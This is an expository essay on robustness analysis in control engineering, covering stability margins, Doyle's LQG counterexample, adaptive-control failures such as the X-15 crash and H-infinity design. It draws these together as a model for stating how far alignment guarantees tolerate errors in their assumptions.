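# Robust control, stability margins and condition numbers as models for alignment guarantees

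## What it means for a guarantee to tolerate wrong assumptions

Robustness analysis studies how far a real system, or the data in a calculation, can depart from its mathematical description before conclusions about it fail. Control engineering and numerical analysis have both developed such analysis in detail. A control engineer who designs an autopilot using a simplified model of an aircraft also reports stability margins, the amounts by which the model can be wrong before the aircraft starts to oscillate out of control. A numerical analyst reports a condition number, which limits how much a small error in a problem's data can grow in its answer. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, now has its own theorems about idealised agents, idealised human judges and idealised training. Real systems fit those descriptions only roughly, so the same question arises of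 how rough the fit can be before the theorems' conclusions fail.

A theorem has the form "if A, then C". If A is false, even slightly, C may still hold exactly, hold roughly or fail outright, and the proof may not show which. For example, two distinct lines with the same slope never meet, but if their slopes differ at all, they do. A weaker conclusion still holds when the difference is small. If the slopes differ by 0.001 and the lines start one metre apart vertically, they stay apart for the next 1,000 metres horizontally.

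In 1940, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam posed the general question of when a theorem's conclusion still holds, exactly or approximately, after its hypotheses are changed slightly, as Rassias recounts in *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings*. Donald Hyers answered it in 1941 for additive functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. He showed that if f(x + y) and f(x) + f(y) differ by at most ε for every x and y, then some additive function lies within ε of f everywhere.

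Hyers's result contains what a user needs from any tolerant guarantee. It specifies which assumption may fail (additivity), how far it may fail and in what measure (the largest miss over all pairs x and y), and what remains true (an additive function is still close by). Engineering has three terms for these ideas. The nominal model is the model that someone designs for or proves a theorem about, as opposed to the real system. The perturbation set is the stated collection of departures from the nominal model over which the conclusion is supposed to hold. The tolerance is the largest departure, in the stated measure, for which it does hold. In the example of the two lines, the tolerance is zero for the conclusion that they never meet.

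### A feedback loop and its two margins

A feedback loop measures what a system does, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. Cruise control reads a car's speed and opens the throttle when the car is too slow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* defines a loop as stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output. In an unstable loop, a small disturbance can grow until a component breaks or reaches its limit.

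Gain and phase describe what happens to a sine wave on one trip round the loop. Gain is the factor by which the wave's height changes, and phase is the shift in its timing, in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. The danger is a wave that returns at its original height and half a cycle late. The loop subtracts the measurement from the target, and subtracting a wave that is half a cycle late is the same as adding the original wave. The oscillation therefore sustains itself with no input. The loop's response at that frequency equals −1, which MIT's *Gain Margin, Phase Margin, and Root Locus* (2024) uses to locate the edge of stability.

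A small example can carry the whole calculation. Let the loop's response be

L(s) = k / (s(s + 1)(s + 2)),

where s is the variable in which engineers write such responses (s = jω, with j the square root of −1, gives the response to a sine wave of frequency ω). One could read it as a motor that turns an antenna. The factor s appears because the angle accumulates the speed, the other two factors are lags of one second and half a second, and k is the gain. The nominal model has k = 1.

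Closing the loop gives 1 + L(s) = 0, or s³ + 3s² + 2s + k = 0. Each root r adds a term to the motion that behaves like e^(rt), so the motion dies away only if every root has a negative real part. At k = 1 the roots are about −2.32 and −0.34 ± 0.56j, which give a slow oscillation that fades. By Routh's test, the roots of a cubic with positive coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1 all have negative real parts exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here that means 3 × 2 > k. KFUPM's *The Root Locus Method* (2003), a set of university lecture notes, reaches the same limit of k = 6 for this loop. At that value the cubic factors into (s + 3)(s² + 2), and the antenna keeps swinging at √2 (about 1.41) radians per second without dying away.

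The gain margin is the range of factors by which one can multiply the loop's gain without making the loop unstable. Here it runs from 0 to 6, and engineers usually quote the upper end.

The phase margin is the extra phase lag, in degrees, that the loop can take before it becomes unstable. To find it, look for the frequency at which a wave returns at its original height:

- The height is unchanged when ω²(1 + ω²)(4 + ω²) = 1, which gives ω ≈ 0.45 radians per second.
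- At that frequency the factor s contributes 90° of lag, and the two slower parts of the motor add about 24° and 12.6°, so the wave returns 126.6° late.
- Trouble starts at 180°, which leaves a phase margin of about 53°.

A delay of τ seconds makes a wave of frequency ω lag by ωτ radians. At 0.45 radians per second, the margin of 53° (0.93 radians) corresponds to a delay of about 2.1 seconds. A slow sensor or a busy computer could delay the signal for almost that long without destabilising the antenna.

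Both margins are tolerances over particular perturbation sets. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) writes the real system as (1 + δ) times the nominal one, where δ is a relative error in a set Δ. For the gain margin of the antenna loop, Δ is the real numbers between −1 and 5. For the phase margin, it is the numbers e^(jφ) − 1 with φ between −53° and 53°. The lecture also explains why it is enough to check that no error in Δ puts a root of the loop on the imaginary axis. The roots move continuously as the nominal loop deforms continuously into the real one, so none can reach the unstable side without crossing that axis. The argument also requires the real open loop to have as many unstable modes as the nominal one, however large the margins are.

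### What the margins leave out

By textbook standards the antenna loop is comfortable. Åström and Murray, in the chapter *Frequency Domain Analysis*, give 30° to 60° and a factor of 2 to 5 as reasonable values. But each margin assumes that the other quantity is exactly right. Raise the gain, and the phase margin shrinks:

| Gain, relative to nominal | Phase margin left | Delay that destabilises the loop |
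|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53° | 2.1 s |
| 2 | 33° | 0.76 s |
| 3 | 20° | 0.36 s |
| 6 | 0° | none needed |

A doubled gain and a one-second delay each use less than half of their own allowance. Together they make the loop unstable.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, construct a worse case: a loop with a phase margin of 45° and a gain range of 0.2 to 2.1 that a small combined error can destabilise, because its response passes very close to −1 at a frequency where neither margin is measured. They add that hand-drawn designs rarely had this problem. A computer that searches over a rich class of controllers can produce it, since it may improve both margins while making the loop more fragile to simultaneous errors. Åström and Murray suggest also measuring the shortest distance from the response to −1. Their cautionary example has a gain margin of 266 and a phase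 margin of 70°, but its distance is only 0.27, below the recommended 0.5 to 0.8, and it oscillates badly after every command. The antenna loop's distance is about 0.64, which is within that range.

A robustness analysis can fail because it measures model error the wrong way. Åström and Murray compare a simple lag, with a time constant of one second and a gain of 100, to the same system with two further lags of 0.025 seconds. Without feedback, the two systems respond almost identically. With the same feedback loop around each, the first is stable and the second is unstable. An engineer who measured the model's error only by how well it predicted the plant without feedback would have called the error negligible.

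A margin also doesn't establish that the real error lies inside it. Seiler and colleagues compare test data from many hard disk drives with the model engineers use to design the controller. The model is accurate at low frequencies but drifts in both gain and phase at high ones, so a phase margin of 45° may be ample for a slow controller and inadequate for a fast one on the same drive. Engineers need measurements like these to judge whether a margin is large enough. When loops interact, small errors in several of them at once can also destabilize a system that would tolerate any one of those errors alone.

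### Rewards, policies and alignment guarantees

Much alignment theory uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process as a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function that scores each step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 (most texts call it the discount factor). A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent aims to maximise the expected total reward, where a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives an equivalent reading in which the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending permanently at every step. With γ = 0.99, the agent behaves as if the process will last about 100 steps on average.

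These definitions yield a tolerance for errors in the reward function. Suppose the designer's reward function differs from the true one by at most e for every state and action. Any policy's total score is then wrong by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which sums to e/(1 − γ). The designer may overrate the policy that looks best by that much and underrate the truly best one by the same amount. So the regret, the true value lost by following the wrong policy, is at most 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 this is 2, out of a possible 100 if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound depends on the largest error anywhere, including in states that no one has visited, so accuracy on average over the training data does not guarantee it.

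An alignment guarantee is a claim that an AI system's behaviour will meet a stated target, under stated assumptions about the people, the system and its surroundings. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that such guarantees are generally out of reach for open-ended deployment, though available for narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Großmann criticises Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that verifies the system against them, because its guarantee still depends on the specification and the world model. Every margin in control engineering is conditional in the same way. The objection is strongest when a guarantee does not include a tolerance for errors in its assumptions, because then no one can judge whether the world model is accurate enough.

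### Worst-case and probabilistic tolerances

A tolerance can mean that the conclusion holds everywhere in the perturbation set, or only for most of it. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) defines a margin of each kind. The worst-case margin is the largest radius of the set at which the requirement holds for every member, and the probabilistic margin is the largest radius at which it holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

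Suppose the antenna's true gain lies somewhere between half and eight times its nominal value. A worst-case claim of stability over that range is false, because any factor of 6 or more destabilises the loop. A probabilistic claim depends on how likely the factors are. If all values in the range are equally likely, the loop is stable with probability 73 per cent. If the factor's logarithm is uniformly distributed, so that the factor is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2, the probability is 90 per cent. The properties of the loop don't determine which distribution is right. Bai, Tempo and Fu start from this problem in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* and look for a distribution that can be defended as a worst case.

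Worst-case claims also carry a risk, because the perturbation set is itself a guess and may not include what actually happens. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) point this out in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, and they think worst-case designers usually overlook it. A worst-case margin covers every perturbation in the set without needing their probabilities, but it guarantees nothing about perturbations outside the set.

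Two considerations favour worst-case guarantees for alignment. The first, which Großmann stresses, is scale. A system that fails once in a million uses and is used ten million times a day fails about ten times a day. The second is selection. A probability of failure describes cases that arise by chance, but attackers search for failures, and training that rewards exploiting errors selects for them.

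Probabilistic guarantees are nonetheless much easier to obtain. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents what people want as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test cases and its own acceptable level of loss on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator holds the system fixed, draws requirements at random, tests each on fresh cases and accepts the system only if it passes them all. If the evaluator draws 600 requirements and tests each on 35 cases, then by the paper's theorem, a system that exceeds the acceptable loss by more than 0.1 on over 1 per cent of the requirements in the population has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted.

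The theorem assumes that the evaluator samples from the population that matters, and the authors leave open whether any such population captures what people intend. The bound can be loosened to allow for error in this assumption. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampled population and the real one give to any event. If the system violates at most 1 per cent of the sampled requirements by that margin, it violates at most 1 per cent plus d of the real ones. With d at 5 per cent, the bound becomes 6 per cent. However, d is hard to measure because the real population includes requirements that no one has thought to write down.

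## Two control designs whose proofs failed under small model errors

Control engineers learned how much tolerance of model error matters from two kinds of controller with correct proofs. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, popular with control theorists in the early 1970s, provably minimises an average penalty. The adaptive controllers of the late 1970s provably stabilised a plant (the system under control) whose parameters were not known in advance. But each proof held only for the model it assumed, and small errors of a kind found in every model of a real plant could make the control loop unstable.

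### The regulator and its guarantee

LQG builds on a simpler design, the linear-quadratic regulator. It acts on the plant's state, a list x of the numbers that sum up its present condition, such as an antenna's angle and speed. The nominal model is ẋ = Ax + Bu, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, u is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The designer chooses weights Q and R, which set the price of being off target and the price of control effort. The regulator then minimises

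∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

over all future time. The solution is a set of constant gains, so the input is always the same weighted sum of the states.

These gains have a useful property that is not part of the cost. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, credit Rudolf Kalman with showing that, for a plant with one input, the loop's response L satisfies |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so it never comes closer than 1 to the critical point −1. Åström and Murray recommend a distance of only 0.5 to 0.8.

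Both margins follow from this by geometry. The response cannot cross the real axis between −2 and 0, so any negative crossing lies at −2 or beyond. Bringing such a crossing to −1 would require cutting the gain by at least half, and raising the gain moves it further away. For the phase margin, take a frequency at which a wave returns at its original height. The response there is at distance 1 from 0 and at least 1 from −1. The closest such point to −1 forms an equilateral triangle with 0 and −1, so it must rotate 60° about 0 to reach −1. The gain may therefore fall to half or grow without limit, or the phase may shift by up to 60° in either direction.

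### Doyle's counterexample

The guarantee assumes that the controller measures every state, which is often impossible or too expensive. LQG instead uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The filter runs a copy of the nominal model with the same input as the plant, and corrects the state estimate in proportion to the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the noise is Gaussian and the model is right, applying the regulator's gains to the filter's estimates gives the lowest average cost of any controller.

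In 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, asked what margins this combination guarantees and showed that the answer is none. Doyle's plant has two states:

- ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v

Here y is the only measurement, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. Without control, the states grow like eᵗ. The design minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² over time, so a larger q leads to tighter control. The optimal input is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

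Now suppose the real plant multiplies the input by m, while the filter's copy of the model still has m = 1. The closed loop's polynomial becomes

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive, and the last one is positive only if m is less than 1 + 1/(df). At q = σ = 1, both f and d are about 4.24, so a gain 5.6 per cent too high destabilises the loop. Routh's test on the whole polynomial gives the lower limit on m. If the controller measures both states and needs no filter, the polynomial is s² + (fm − 2)s + 1, and the loop is stable for every m above 2/f.

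| q and σ | Gain rise that destabilises LQG | Gain loss that destabilises LQG | Safe gain factors with both states measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 7.9% | above 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67% | 6.2% | above 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0096% | 0.95% | above 0.02 |

As q and σ rise, the regulator with full measurement becomes more tolerant and the LQG design becomes less tolerant. The first column never exceeds 6.25 per cent, whatever q and σ are, because f and d are always at least 4. The failure can also be slow enough for a short test to miss. If q = σ = 1, time is in seconds and the gain is 6 per cent too high, the state drifts away, doubling about once a minute.

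The reason is that the last coefficient is the difference between 1 + df and m·df. At q = σ = 100 it is about 149.8 − 148.8m. This equals exactly 1 when m = 1, but an error of one percent in m can change it by more than 1. At zero frequency the loop's response is −df/(1 + df), which is only 0.053 from the critical point when q = σ = 1. Optimality does not prevent this, because the cost function is evaluated at m = 1 and does not penalize instability at any other value. Demanding better performance from the nominal model increases df, so an even smaller percentage error in m can make the loop unstable.

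Lehtomaki and colleagues trace the lost margins to the model inside the filter. They prove that LQG keeps the regulator's margins if that model changes along with the plant. An engineer cannot change the model to match an unknown error, and the guarantee disappears if the model stays fixed.

### Whether the noise model is to blame

With q and both noise intensities set to 1, the loop is fragile even without Doyle's unusual noise model. In his model, the disturbance w enters both states equally, so slow disturbances hardly show in the measured output. A more usual assumption is that the disturbance enters where the input does, as when a gust pushes an aircraft the same way as its control surfaces. With that change, the loop tolerates gain factors from 0.91 to 1.08, which is scarcely better than with Doyle's noise.

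The noise model matters more for the remedy, which is to design the filter for an enormous disturbance at the input. With a disturbance intensity of 10⁶, the safe range of gain widens to between 0.52 and 6.05. At 10¹² it is 0.47 to 167, close to what full measurement would give. With Doyle's noise, the same step makes the design worse, and at 10¹² raising the gain by about one part in four million destabilises the loop.

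Lehtomaki and colleagues describe this remedy as a general procedure. It works for minimum-phase plants, which roughly means plants that do not first move the wrong way when pushed. It restores the margins at the plant's input, and a mirror-image procedure restores them at the output, but neither procedure ensures margins at both places. The resulting filter is no longer optimal for the noise that the designer actually expects. Doyle had suggested exploring fictitious noise of this kind, but in his 1978 note he mainly advised engineers to check the margins of each LQG design, as they had always done with older methods.

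The plant itself isn't especially hard to control robustly. A conventional three-term controller, which acts on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, can stabilise it for any gain factor above a third. Doyle also wrote that stable, minimum-phase plants can have vanishing margins under LQG, but did not include an example.

### A submarine, a fighter and the regulator's own limits

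Engineers had already met disappointing results in practice. *Editorial* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), a history that introduces a journal's special issue, describes two design studies from the mid-1970s. In a classified study for the Trident submarine, an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader fighter recommended using "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what pure theory had produced. Safonov and Fan attribute both results to inadequate attention to stability margins when several loops operate at once. Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had warned in 1971 that a design should tolerate any combination of changes in loop gain, and that optimal designs did not ensure this.

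The Trident study supports a narrower conclusion than Doyle's example does. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that the loop became unstable when one of the submarine's two actuators saturated, or reached its limit. Saturation acts like a fall in gain, and a large enough fall takes the gain below half its design value, the minimum that even the regulator with full measurement needs. So the Kalman filter may not have been at fault. They also describe a modified design by P. K. Wong and Michael Athans, for plants that are stable without control, which tolerates a gain reduction to zero.

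The regulator's margins also cover errors at only one point in the loop. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that, with several inputs, the guarantee holds for each input separately only if the matrix R penalizes each input independently. If R contains terms that couple the inputs, the margins can be arbitrarily small, because the guarantee then applies at a point inside the controller rather than at the plant's physical inputs.

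Even with one input, the guarantee says nothing about gain errors elsewhere in the plant. Zhang and Fu made this point in 1996 with an example that Holmberg (2001), in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins"*, discusses. Two simple blocks stand in series. The first accumulates the input to give x₁, and the second produces x₂, which equals x₁ minus the accumulated sum of x₁. The controller measures both, and for a suitable cost the optimal input is

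u = −(2√r + r)x₁ + r·x₂,

where r is a number that grows as the designer demands faster control. This loop is stable for every positive gain at the input. Now let the second block's gain be 1 + δ instead of 1. The loop's polynomial becomes s² + (2√r − rδ)s + r(1 + δ), so it loses stability at δ = 2/√r. With r = 10,000, an error of 2 per cent is enough. Here too the controller subtracts two large, nearly equal quantities.

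Zhang and Fu proposed a modified controller to fix the problem. Holmberg found that it failed to stabilise even the nominal plant, because it relied on cancelling a mode that does not die away. They accepted the correction and repaired the controller.

### Adaptive control and the X-15

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs. The idea appealed to aircraft designers because an aircraft responds very differently at different speeds and altitudes. The lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) call the early work "the brave era", when engineers devised schemes and flew them without analysis.

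The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its own output for oscillations near 0.5 cycles per second, where the designers expected instability to appear. It cut its gains when the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised them otherwise, which kept the gains as high as they could be without visible instability. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, but the design deliberately gave up most of its gain margin for performance.

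On 15 November 1967 this aircraft crashed and killed its pilot. An electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. It was pointing 15° to the right of its flight path when it reached its peak height of 266,000 feet, and it then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now in an inverted dive. The adaptive controller began a sustained oscillation that prevented recovery from the dive, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

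Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the wing's control surfaces, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near its peak height, spun and developed the same oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking that preceded the drift, or the recovery from the spin. The researchers had no recorded data from the flight and worked from radio transcripts, so the 80 per cent figure is plausible but unmeasured. In their later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they describe more cautiously how the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

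They also ran the same simulation with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, and it completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation can't support so broad a claim, because it tested a failure the controller was designed to handle. The design explicitly allows for an unknown loss of control effectiveness and for known actuator limits.

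### What the stability proofs of the 1970s assumed

The MH-96 had no stability proof. At the end of the 1970s, theorists proved stability for other adaptive controllers. Their proofs allowed the plant's parameters to be completely unknown but assumed some knowledge of its structure. The response of a linear plant is a ratio of two polynomials in s. The roots of the denominator are called poles, and the roots of the numerator are called zeros. The proofs required the designer to know exactly how many more poles than zeros the plant had, and to know an upper limit on the number of poles.

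Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that no physical plant meets the first condition, because sensors, actuators and flexible parts all add fast dynamics that the model omits. The proofs needed the condition to justify assuming that the phase shift in a key part of the loop does not exceed 90° at any frequency, and models of physical systems are especially inaccurate about phase at high frequencies. The proofs also left out persistent disturbances, such as the hum from mains electricity.

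Their counterexample uses a nominal plant with one pole, 2/(s + 1). The real plant multiplies this by 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds two fast and heavily damped poles. At one radian per second, the extra factor changes a wave's height by less than 1 per cent and delays it by about 7.5°. The controller applies the input

u = k_r·r + k_y·y,

where r is the command and y the measured output. It compares y with the output of a reference model, which represents the desired behaviour. Each gain then changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies.

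With the gains frozen at their starting values, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, the real loop is very robust. Its polynomial is s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y, and Routh's test shows that it stays stable until k_y passes about −17. That is 26 times the starting value. But once the researchers switched the learning on, most of their test signals destabilised it:

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
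|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles, gains drift, then unstable |
| 0 | constant, 3 | output settles, gains drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (√259), the real plant under these starting gains delays a wave by half a cycle. The learning rule multiplies the error by a signal, accumulates the product and multiplies by the signal again. If the error and the signal contain the same sine wave, the rule's output contains it too, with a height that grows in proportion to time. Rohrs and colleagues say that the rule therefore has infinite gain. This also rules out a stability proof by the small-gain theorem, which requires the gains round a loop to multiply to less than 1. At 16.1 radians per second, the growing wave comes back reversed and reinforces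 itself. With the sinusoidal command, the loop became unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that would be safe if they were held fixed.

At 8 radians per second the delay is only 133°, and the instability has a different cause. The disturbance adds matching sine waves to the measured output and the error. Their product has a nonzero average, and the gain k_y accumulates this product and so drifts steadily towards the value at which the loop becomes unstable. The output can look settled for a long time while this happens.

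Halving the disturbance that remains at the output halves both factors in the product, so the drift takes four times as long but doesn't stop. For the constant commands that the researchers tried, the tolerance for a persistent disturbance was therefore zero, although a small disturbance might take a long time to cause a failure.

### Repairs and what they require

The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the milder 1985 journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues recommend them only where a "safety net", such as a switch to a known stable controller, can guarantee stability. They also acknowledge other researchers' proposal that command signals rich enough to reveal the plant's parameters might solve the problem.

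Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, developed this explanation in a commentary printed with the article. A constant command supplies only enough information to fix one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In the example, the output settles at the command when k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, and also when k_r = 10.5 and k_y = −10. Because a constant command does not distinguish between these pairs, a small disturbance can push the gains along the line that joins them and on towards instability. A sine wave of low enough frequency and large enough amplitude fixes both gains. Åström suggested following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by adding a test signal or switching the learning off when the command does not supply enough information.

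Rohrs and colleagues accepted that rich signals can make the nominal loop stable enough to absorb some model error and some disturbance, but they warned that the amount it can absorb may be extremely small. They also pointed out that the usual test for richness counts signals at any frequency, including the ones that destabilised their example. The signal has to be rich at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough there to outweigh everything else. Filtering the output did not solve the problem, and filtering the error only moved the dangerous command to a lower frequency.

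Three other repairs change the learning rule itself:

- A dead zone stops the learning whenever the error is smaller than a set threshold. The designer must know how large the disturbances can be, and the controller gives up on removing errors below that size.
- Leakage continually pulls the gains back towards chosen values. It limits drift without needing a bound on the disturbance, but it also pulls the gains away from the right values when there is no disturbance.
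- Projection confines the gains to a range fixed in advance. The designer must know a range that contains good gains and excludes dangerous ones.

In the counterexample, a projection that held k_y between −5 and 0 would stop the slow drift long before −17. Choosing that range requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model omits. The loop driven at 16.1 radians per second also became unstable at gains that would have been safe if frozen, so a safe range for fixed gains does not prove that changing gains are safe. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a form of projection makes an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics, for linear plants whose states are all measurable. They describe the general question as a long-standing problem, and LQG designers could not meet the condition that all states be measurable.

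Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the Rohrs example among the failures that the field had to explain and remedy before engineers could trust adaptive control. Anderson says the example "attempted to disqualify" all adaptive control algorithms, which fits the 1983 conclusions better than the revised ones. The list also includes a problem with learning in general. A model learned from a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so changing the gains on the basis of that model can itself cause instability. Åström and Murray's two plants, which differ noticeably only under feedback, illustrate the same problem. An adaptive controller gathers data under its present gains, and those data may not reveal how the plant will behave under the next ones.

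## H-infinity control: guarantees over a whole set of models

The design problems behind LQG and the early adaptive controllers ignored the fact that every model omits some dynamics. Safonov and Fan recall that in early 1975 control theorists had no notation for a stability margin across several loops and assumed that the model was accurate enough. Robust control, which developed over the next decade, made model error part of the design problem. The designer specifies a nominal model and a set of perturbations to it, then looks for one controller that stabilises every resulting plant.

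For some sets of plants, no single controller can stabilize every member. Suppose the plant is either 1/s or −1/s, so the designer does not know which way it will move. A controller N(s)/D(s) gives the closed-loop polynomial sD + N for one plant and sD − N for the other. These polynomials have the same leading coefficient and opposite constant terms, so at least one has a root that is positive or zero, and that loop is not stable.

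*A condition for robust stabilizability* (Kwakernaak, 1982) gives conditions under which one controller can stabilize a whole set of plants. For plants with one input and one output, the main conditions are that the gain at very high frequencies always has the same sign and that the zeros stay within a bounded region of the stable half-plane. The theorem allows any number of unstable poles, but it excludes plants with additional fast lags, the same kind of modeling error that made the adaptive controllers fail. H-infinity control was designed to include such errors.

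### The norm and the small-gain theorem

The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which the system can amplify the size of any input, where the size of a signal u is the square root of its energy, ‖u‖ = √(∫u² dt). For a system with one input and one output, the norm equals the peak of the frequency response, because a long enough burst of a sine wave at the peak frequency comes arbitrarily close to the worst case.

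LQG uses a quadratic norm, which averages over all frequencies. The system 0.01/(s + 0.0001) has a quadratic norm of only 0.71, yet it amplifies very slow signals 100 times. A feedback loop can go unstable at a single frequency, so a low average does not rule out instability. The H-infinity norm is also useful because the norm of two systems in series is at most the product of their norms. Zames and Francis (1983), in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, point to the advantages of such multiplicative measures when the plant is uncertain.

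The property leads directly to the small-gain theorem, which goes back to Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. Connect two stable systems H₁ and H₂ in a loop, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be their largest amplifications. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop is stable. To see why, let outside signals u₁ and u₂ enter the loop, so that the signals inside it satisfy

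e₁ = u₁ + H₂e₂ and e₂ = u₂ + H₁e₁.

Taking sizes and substituting the second equation into the first gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖,

and therefore

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖u₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

Each trip round the loop shrinks the signal, so the contributions from all the trips add up to a finite total. The rearrangement is valid only if ‖e₁‖ is finite. In the full proof, we therefore measure every signal only up to a finite time T, derive a bound that does not depend on T, and then let T go to infinity.

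Applying the theorem requires only the gains of H₁ and H₂, not their equations. It also holds for nonlinear and time-varying systems. Safonov and Fan write that before the mid-1970s control engineers regarded it as "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists". The theorem became central once they used H₂ to represent the unknown error in a model.

### A test for every plant in the set

Designers can write the real plant as the nominal one multiplied by 1 + w(s)Δ(s). They choose the weight w, which gives the largest relative error at each frequency. Δ can be any stable system whose norm is at most 1, so the error can have any phase. A typical weight is small at low frequencies and exceeds 1 at high frequencies, where the model may be entirely wrong.

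Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, derive the stability test from a picture. At each frequency the nominal loop's response is a point L, and the real response lies somewhere in a disc around it of radius |wL|. The distance from L to the critical point −1 is |1 + L|. The disc misses −1 if |wL| < |1 + L|, which is the same as |wT| < 1, where

T = L / (1 + L)

is the complementary sensitivity, the closed loop's response from command to output. So the loop is stable for every plant in the set if

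‖wT‖∞ < 1.

The argument requires the nominal closed loop to be stable and every plant in the set to have the same number of unstable modes. The small-gain theorem gives the same condition, because the part of the loop connected to Δ has gain |wT|. The test is also exact for this set, because if |wT| reaches 1 at any frequency, some allowed Δ has the right phase to put the loop response on −1.

For the antenna loop with gain 1, T = 1/(s³ + 3s² + 2s + 1), whose magnitude peaks at 1.11 near 0.44 radians per second. The loop therefore tolerates any relative error of constant size below 1/1.11, or 90 per cent, whatever its phase. This covers gain factors from 0.1 to 1.9, while the gain margin alone allowed factors up to 6. For a delay of τ seconds, the relative error has size 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, and the test certifies delays up to about 1.7 seconds, while the true limit is 2.1. The test gives smaller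 limits than the classical margins, but it covers gain and phase errors together. A doubled gain with a one-second delay fails the test, whereas it passed both classical margins even though it destabilised the loop.

H-infinity synthesis searches for a controller that makes such a norm as small as possible. George Zames set out the approach in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), which also shows that uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve. The designer usually wants T to be small where the model is poor, and the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback multiplies disturbances, to be small where performance matters. Since S + T = 1, they cannot both be small at the same frequency. If a second weight w_P specifies the performance requirement, every plant in the set meets it if and only if |w_P S| + |wT| < 1 at all frequencies. Synthesis programs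 commonly minimise the peak of √(|w_P S|² + |wT|²) instead, which Skogestad and Postlethwaite show is within a factor of √2 of the exact condition.

### Two loops that fail together

Doyle's example of small errors that combine across loops, from the late 1970s, is a body spinning about one axis, with controlled rotation rates p and q about the other two. The spin couples the rates:

- ṗ = aq + u₁
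- q̇ = −ap + u₂

with a = 10. The controller sets u₁ = −(p + aq) and u₂ = −(q − ap). The coupling terms cancel, leaving ṗ = −p and q̇ = −q, so both rates die away in about a second.

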